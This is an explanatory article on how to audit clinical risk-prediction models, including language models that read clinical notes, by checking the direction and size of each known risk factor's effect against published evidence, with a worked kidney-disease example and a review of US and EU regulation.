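Researchers usually check a model against medical knowledge by listing the inputs with the highest SHAP values and then citing studies in which those inputs also mattered. In *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs*, Cifci, Öney and colleagues (2025) did this for a neural network that predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.96. In the abstract, they name changes in lactate, changes in creatinine and the use of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) as the main drivers of risk. In the methods section, they instead name age, sodium trends, vasopressor adjustments and variation in breathing. They say each list fits clinical understanding, although only vasopressors appear on both. So many measurements predict death in intensive care that almost any list of top inputs would pass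 this check.

Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which a model fails if its main predictors lack a plausible mechanism or if their ranking changes a lot when researchers repeat the analysis on 1,000 resamples of the patients. Their example is a model of *E. coli* infection in intensive care, whose top five inputs were sex, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium. A reviewer would check whether each input makes sense, but a model that ignored urinary catheters, a common route of *E. coli* infection, could have the same top five and a stable ranking.

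To find an omission, an auditor has to take the known risk factors from the literature and check each one in the model. Liu and Yang found an omission by accident in their stroke audits. They were drawing factors at random from a list of ten established risk factors and reversing their effects in the model. One factor had almost no effect in the unaltered model, so there was nothing to reverse and they drew another. An auditor who looked only at a chart of top features would probably have missed this. The omission may not be a flaw in the model, because its inputs also included stroke syndromes that doctors define partly by the same symptoms.

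The literature is also a more reliable starting point than unexpected relationships in a model. All 17 established relationships that Liu and Yang tested held in later patients, compared with 11% of the unexpected ones.

### Agreement scores

A fuller comparison ranks all the factors by importance and measures how well the model's ranking agrees with the experts' ranking. Top-*k* overlap is the share of the experts' *k* most important factors that are also in the model's top *k*. If the two top tens share nine factors, the overlap is 0.9 regardless of how important the missing factor is.

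Rank correlation uses the whole list. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of factors and *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of factor *i*. A score of 1 means identical rankings.

Suppose the model ignores the experts' most important factor and otherwise agrees with them completely. That factor drops from first to last, a difference of *n* − 1 places, and every other factor moves up one. The squared differences add up to *n*(*n* − 1), which gives

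$$\rho = 1-\frac{6}{n+1}$$

With 10 factors the score is 0.45, which looks poor. With 20 it is 0.71, and with 58, the number of predictors in the Scottish study of falls, it is 0.90. Adding minor factors to the list improves the score even though the model still lacks the most important one.

These scores also don't measure the direction or size of effects. A model that halved or reversed every effect would keep the same order of importance and score a perfect 1. A high score therefore doesn't rule out any of the faults an auditor is looking for, though a low one is worth investigating.

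### Step 1: write the evidence table

An evidence table lists each known risk factor with the direction and size of effect that clinical studies support. The auditor should write the table before seeing any explanation of the model, because afterwards it is easy to find a supporting paper for almost any input. Each factor needs several entries, and PREVENT could supply most of those for diabetes in a model of heart disease in women.

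| Entry | Diabetes |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Cardiovascular disease within 10 years |
| Role | Risk factor |
| Direction | Raises risk |
| Size | Odds ratio of about 4.1 at age 35, 2.4 at 55 and 1.4 at 75 |
| Adjusted for | Age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, smoking, blood pressure drugs and statins |
| Population | American cohorts |
| Strength of evidence | About 3.3 million adults, with tests on about as many others; shows association, not cause |
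| Possible proxies | Diabetes drugs, blood sugar results |

The outcome entry can prevent a false alarm. In the bladder cancer study, for example, the best evidence for patients on long-term treatment linked stage mainly to progression and death, not to recurrence.

The role entry matters because how a model should use a factor depends on the factor's place in the course of a disease. In *Medical idioms for clinical Bayesian network development*, Kyrimi, Neves and colleagues (2020) sort medical facts into conditions, their symptoms, signs and test results, risk factors, hidden disease mechanisms, treatments, and the patient's other illnesses. If a model includes both a risk factor and a test result that the factor affects, the factor's own effect should be smaller than in a study without the test.

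Sometimes a reversed effect is correct. Kyrimi and colleagues describe "explaining away": when two diseases can each cause the same finding, confirming one makes the other less likely. For example, heart failure raises the risk of pneumonia, but in a model that diagnoses pneumonia in breathless patients, known heart failure can rightly lower the probability of pneumonia because it already accounts for the breathlessness.

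The auditor should also decide in advance how big a gap would count as a fault. One option is to flag any effect outside the published 95% confidence interval. But with 30 factors, even a perfect model would probably fall outside one or two of the intervals, so the auditor should investigate a single miss before anyone changes the model.

A language model can draft the table quickly. GPT-6 Astra could evidently supply most of the stroke risk factors, since it recognised seven of eight planted reversals without a list. The main danger is rows with no evidence behind them. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) added irrelevant facts to patients' records and asked language models to score the risk of hospitalisation. The models treated many of these facts as raising or lowering the risk and gave medical-sounding reasons. Having a driving licence raised one score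 by 0.5, supposedly because of barriers to care, and being bilingual lowered another by 0.5, supposedly because it protects the brain.

An auditor who uses a language model to draft the table of risk factors can test it by including a few irrelevant factors in the request. If the draft says that these raise or lower risk, its other rows are suspect too. Whatever the result, someone needs to read the study cited in each row. A missing risk factor is harder to notice, so the auditor should also compare the draft with the risk factors listed in current guidelines. This comparison matters most when the audited model is also a language model, because both may have learned from the same texts and miss the same risk factors.

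### Step 2: check the inputs and the records

The remaining steps use an invented example. A hospital is auditing a model that predicts death within a year of a heart attack, and chronic kidney disease is a known risk factor. A typical patient without it has a 20% risk. The published odds ratio for kidney disease is 2, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 2.5. A 20% risk means odds of 0.25, which kidney disease doubles to 0.5. The same patient with kidney disease should therefore have a 33.3% risk.

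The auditor first checks whether kidney disease is among the model's inputs. If it isn't, the auditor can skip to step 5, which still works if the hospital has the diagnosis in its own records.

Next, the auditor checks how well the training data recorded the risk factor. A quick test is to compare the share of patients recorded with the diagnosis to the share expected from published studies. The auditor also checks what the codes mean. In the pneumonia dataset, for example, zero stood for both normal and missing heart rates. Wrong diagnoses weaken the effect a model can learn. If half the patients with kidney disease in their records didn't have the disease, the group's risk would be 26.7% instead of 33.3%, and an accurate model would learn an odds ratio of about 1.5.

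### Step 3: test the direction

The auditor marks kidney disease as present in each patient's record, keeps everything else the same, and checks that the predicted risk doesn't fall. The invented model passes because the predicted risk rises for every patient.

### Step 4: compare the size

The same predictions show how strongly the model responds. For each of *n* patients, the auditor takes the log-odds with the factor, subtracts the log-odds without it, and averages the result:

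$$\hat b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\operatorname{logit} f(x_i,\text{factor present})-\operatorname{logit} f(x_i,\text{factor absent})\Bigr]$$

Here *f* is the predicted risk, *x*ᵢ is the rest of patient *i*'s record, and logit converts a probability to log-odds. The auditor should repeat the calculation in groups where the effect might differ, such as younger and older patients.

The invented model adds only 0.10 to the log-odds of death for kidney disease, an odds ratio of 1.11. The published odds ratio of 2 corresponds to 0.69, so the model has about 14% of the expected effect. Its 0.10 is also far below the bottom of the confidence interval, 0.47. The model predicts a risk of 21.6% for the typical patient with kidney disease, while the published figure implies 33.3%. Among 1,000 such patients, it would predict about 117 fewer deaths than the published figure implies.

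Before calling this a fault, the auditor needs to check that the two numbers measure the same thing. Some papers report a risk ratio, which multiplies the risk itself. A risk ratio of 2 would mean a risk of 40%, not 33.3%.

The studies may also have adjusted for different variables. Suppose that, without kidney disease, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 60% risk. If kidney disease doubles the odds for every patient, these risks rise to 18.2% and 75%. The average risk rises from 35% to 46.6%, an odds ratio of only 1.62. A study that didn't adjust for whatever separates the two halves would report 1.62, while a correct model with that information would show 2. This happens even if kidney disease is equally common in both halves.

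The reverse problem is more common in an audit. The model may have an input that the published study did not adjust for, such as creatinine, a blood marker of poor kidney function. In the model, creatinine would then account for part of the effect that the study reported for kidney disease.

### Step 5: check calibration among patients who have the factor

To find out whether creatinine makes up the difference, the auditor compares the model's predictions with outcomes in real patients who have kidney disease. The auditor leaves the patients' records unchanged, including their creatinine results. The model should not have been trained on these patients' data.

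Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients with kidney disease, each of whom would otherwise have a 20% risk. The same small effect in step 4 could occur with any of these results.

| Situation | Deaths the model predicts | Deaths that occur |
|---|---|---|
| The model underweights kidney disease | 216 | 333 |
| Creatinine acts as a proxy | 333 | 333 |
| Kidney disease has little effect on these patients | 216 | 216 |

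If the model underweights kidney disease, it predicts far too few deaths. But if creatinine is acting as a proxy for the disease, the patients' high creatinine adds the missing 0.59 to the log-odds, and the total is right. Step 4 couldn't reveal this because it left creatinine unchanged.

A model that relies on a proxy can still underestimate some patients' risk. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 have no creatinine result and the model treats a missing result as normal. It predicts 22 deaths among these 100, but 33 occur. Across all 1,000, it predicts 322 deaths and 333 occur, so it appears well calibrated overall. The auditor should check calibration separately in patients who have the factor but not the proxy.

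This step is less reliable for small groups. With 30 patients, the underweighting model would predict between 6 and 7 deaths when about 10 were expected, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. A hospital may need to pool several years of records or work with other hospitals.

In the last row of the table, the model is right about these patients even though it contradicts the literature, perhaps because the hospital treats kidney disease unusually well. Calibration can't show whether the model would still be right in a hospital that doesn't. The asthma rule in the pneumonia model had the same problem.

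### Step 6: remove the factor and refit

Removing information helps show which inputs the model's predictions depend on. The simplest method is to shuffle one column of the data, so that each patient gets another patient's value, and see how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling the kidney disease column will make little difference in either of the first two situations, because the model barely uses it. Shuffling creatinine as well will worsen calibration among patients with kidney disease if the model was getting that information from creatinine.

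The auditor should judge the damage by calibration in those patients, not by the AUC, which barely registered frailty in the heart failure data.

Refitting means training a new model, which can answer different questions:

- If creatinine is a proxy, a model trained without it should give kidney disease a larger effect, closer to 0.69.
- If the model underweights kidney disease, a plain logistic regression on the same data may find an effect near 0.69. The data then contain the effect, and the original program failed to learn it, perhaps because its settings suppress rare inputs.
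- If the regression also finds only about 0.10, the training data are the likelier culprit. The records may be poor, or the patients may differ from the hospital's own.

When an auditor drops a factor and refits the model, the new model's behaviour is only indirect evidence about the original. If accuracy stays about the same, the remaining inputs can replace the factor, but the original model may still have used it.

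Most hospitals can't refit a commercial model because they don't have the training data. They can do steps 3 and 4 if the vendor lets them run test patients through the model. If they also have outcomes for their own patients, they can do step 5 and the shuffling. For developers, Abbas and colleagues estimate that an audit of direction, including one refit, takes an afternoon.

### Step 7: find the cause and choose a remedy

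The results of the earlier steps narrow down why the model and the literature differ.

| What the audit found | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The factor is not an input | The developers left it out | Add it and refit, or tell doctors to allow for it themselves |
| The records are sparse or unreliable | Poor data | Fix the records or the handling of missing values, then refit |
| The effect is too small and the model predicts too few events | Underweighting | Refit, or take the size of the effect from published studies |
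| The effect is too small but the number of events is right | A proxy | Keep the model, and monitor patients in whom the factor and the proxy disagree |
| The effect is small or reversed, and outcomes match it | Treatment, different patients or wrong evidence | Don't use the model to decide treatment until data from elsewhere or a trial settle the question |

Choosing a remedy before doing step 5 can make a good model worse. If the model underweights kidney disease, adding 0.59 to the log-odds of patients who have it raises their predicted risk of death to the correct 33.3%. But if the model already adds that 0.59 through creatinine, the same remedy adds it twice, and the model predicts a 47.5% risk when the actual risk is 33.3%.

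A monotonic constraint wouldn't help in this example, because the effect already has the right sign. After any remedy, the auditor should repeat steps 3 to 5 for every factor in the table, since refitting can shift an effect from one input to another.

### Models that read clinical notes

A model that reads clinical notes has no separate column for kidney disease, so the auditor has to add the disease by editing the note. Software engineers call this kind of check behavioural testing, because it tests only how a program's output responds to its input. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted it to language software with a tool called CheckList. In a user study, people with the tool wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

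van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, used the approach on three models that predict death in hospital from admission notes. They took 9,829 notes and rewrote the patient's age in each one, from 18 up to a label for "over 90", leaving the rest of the note unchanged. The models had the same design and the same final training data, and differed only in the text they had learned from earlier.

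| Model | AUC for death | Response to age |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 0.843 | Small rise in risk after 60, steeper after 90 |
| CORe | 0.840 | Close to the pattern in the training data |
| BioBERT | 0.826 | None below 90 |

BioBERT had ignored age, one of the strongest known risk factors for death, but its AUC was less than two percentage points below the best. Nobody planted this fault, and an auditor with age on a list of risk factors would have found it immediately. The models also seemed not to treat ages as ordered numbers. For example, they gave higher risks of an irregular heartbeat at 73 than at 74.

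Van Aken and colleagues deliberately didn't compare the predictions for edited notes with the patients' outcomes. So the test doesn't show whether BioBERT underestimates older patients' risk or whether the illnesses in their notes act as a proxy for age. Finding out would take a calibration check like the one in step 5.

Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, extended the method to vital signs in intensive care notes. They used clinical guidelines to divide each vital sign into ranges from normal to very high or very low, then moved one sign at a time to a different range. In full notes, eight language models' predicted risk of death changed in the expected direction 67.1% of the time on average, compared with 87.9% in short templates that contained little besides the vital signs. The researchers suggest that the other information in a full note dilutes the vital signs,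 so models may give too little weight to important changes.

The results for four of the models on full notes show how little accuracy reveals about this.

| Model | Accuracy | Risk moved in the expected direction | Edits that changed the predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88% | 64.6% | 4.1% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 82% | 54.8% | 4.0% |
| Meditron3-Phi4-14B | 41% | 69.8% | 0.6% |
| Phi4-14B | 28% | 73.1% | 0.9% |

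Only 7% of the patients died, so a program that always predicted survival would have been 93% accurate. Testing only the direction of a model's response can also miss a problem. Meditron3's average response to each level of severity went in the right direction, but its predicted probabilities barely changed. One abnormal vital sign often shouldn't change a prediction from survival to death, but it should change the probability more than it did in Meditron3.

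Some of the answers marked "wrong" may result from faults in the evidence table. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues count a systolic pressure of 120 to 139 as worse than one of 90 to 119. That makes sense for long-term heart risk, but in intensive care low pressure is usually the more urgent danger. A model whose predicted risk of death fell as pressure rose from 100 to 125 may therefore have been right. The researchers acknowledge that they treat very high and very low values as equally severe, although the effects may differ.

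Auditors of text models also need tests in which the prediction should stay the same. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase to a case, such as a need for an interpreter, without changing the symptoms or vital signs. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), 11 models lost an average of 9.8 percentage points of accuracy when the same illness was described in a patient's words instead of a clinician's. The strongest prompt the researchers tried still left a loss of 7.7 points.

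A model that updates its estimates during a hospital stay needs another such test. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) describes a test that holds the patient's current evidence fixed and changes only the previous risk estimate, from 10% to 90%. If the new estimate closely follows the previous one, the model may be giving too little weight to the patient's condition.

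An audit needs both tests in which the answer should stay the same and tests in which it should change. A model that ignores its input passes every test of the first kind, and a model that reacts to any edit can appear sensitive to disease in the second.

### Reporting standards and regulation

Researchers use TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for papers about prediction models, to report how they chose the inputs, how well the model discriminates and is calibrated, and how they addressed fairness. They can complete every item without comparing any risk factor's effect in the model with published evidence, but they can also publish an evidence table and its results alongside the checklist.

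Since January 2025, US rules have required developers of certified health record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the intended use, uses that are out of scope, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether the tool uses certain demographic, social and health data. These facts help with steps 1 and 2, but they don't include the direction or size of any effect. A proposal would remove the requirement to provide them. In a February 2026 letter about that proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the facts to a nutrition label.

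A new rule from ONC, the federal office that sets standards for health record software, ends the requirement on 28 December 2026 (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). It also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. Some objectors replied that the labels were mainly for the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside FDA review, which leaves only the discrimination rule. That rule wouldn't normally catch a model that gives too little weight to kidney disease.

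In the European Union, the main law for medical AI in late 2026 is the Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to support their claims about safety and performance with clinical evidence. The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, such as providing instructions that help users interpret the output, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Neither law specifically requires a factor-by-factor comparison with published effects.

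A hospital that wants this audit will therefore usually have to put it in the purchase contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for the 31 facts in the contract and again with every update to the model. The audit also requires a full list of inputs and their codes, permission to test the model on invented patients, and stored predictions that the hospital can compare with its own patients' outcomes.
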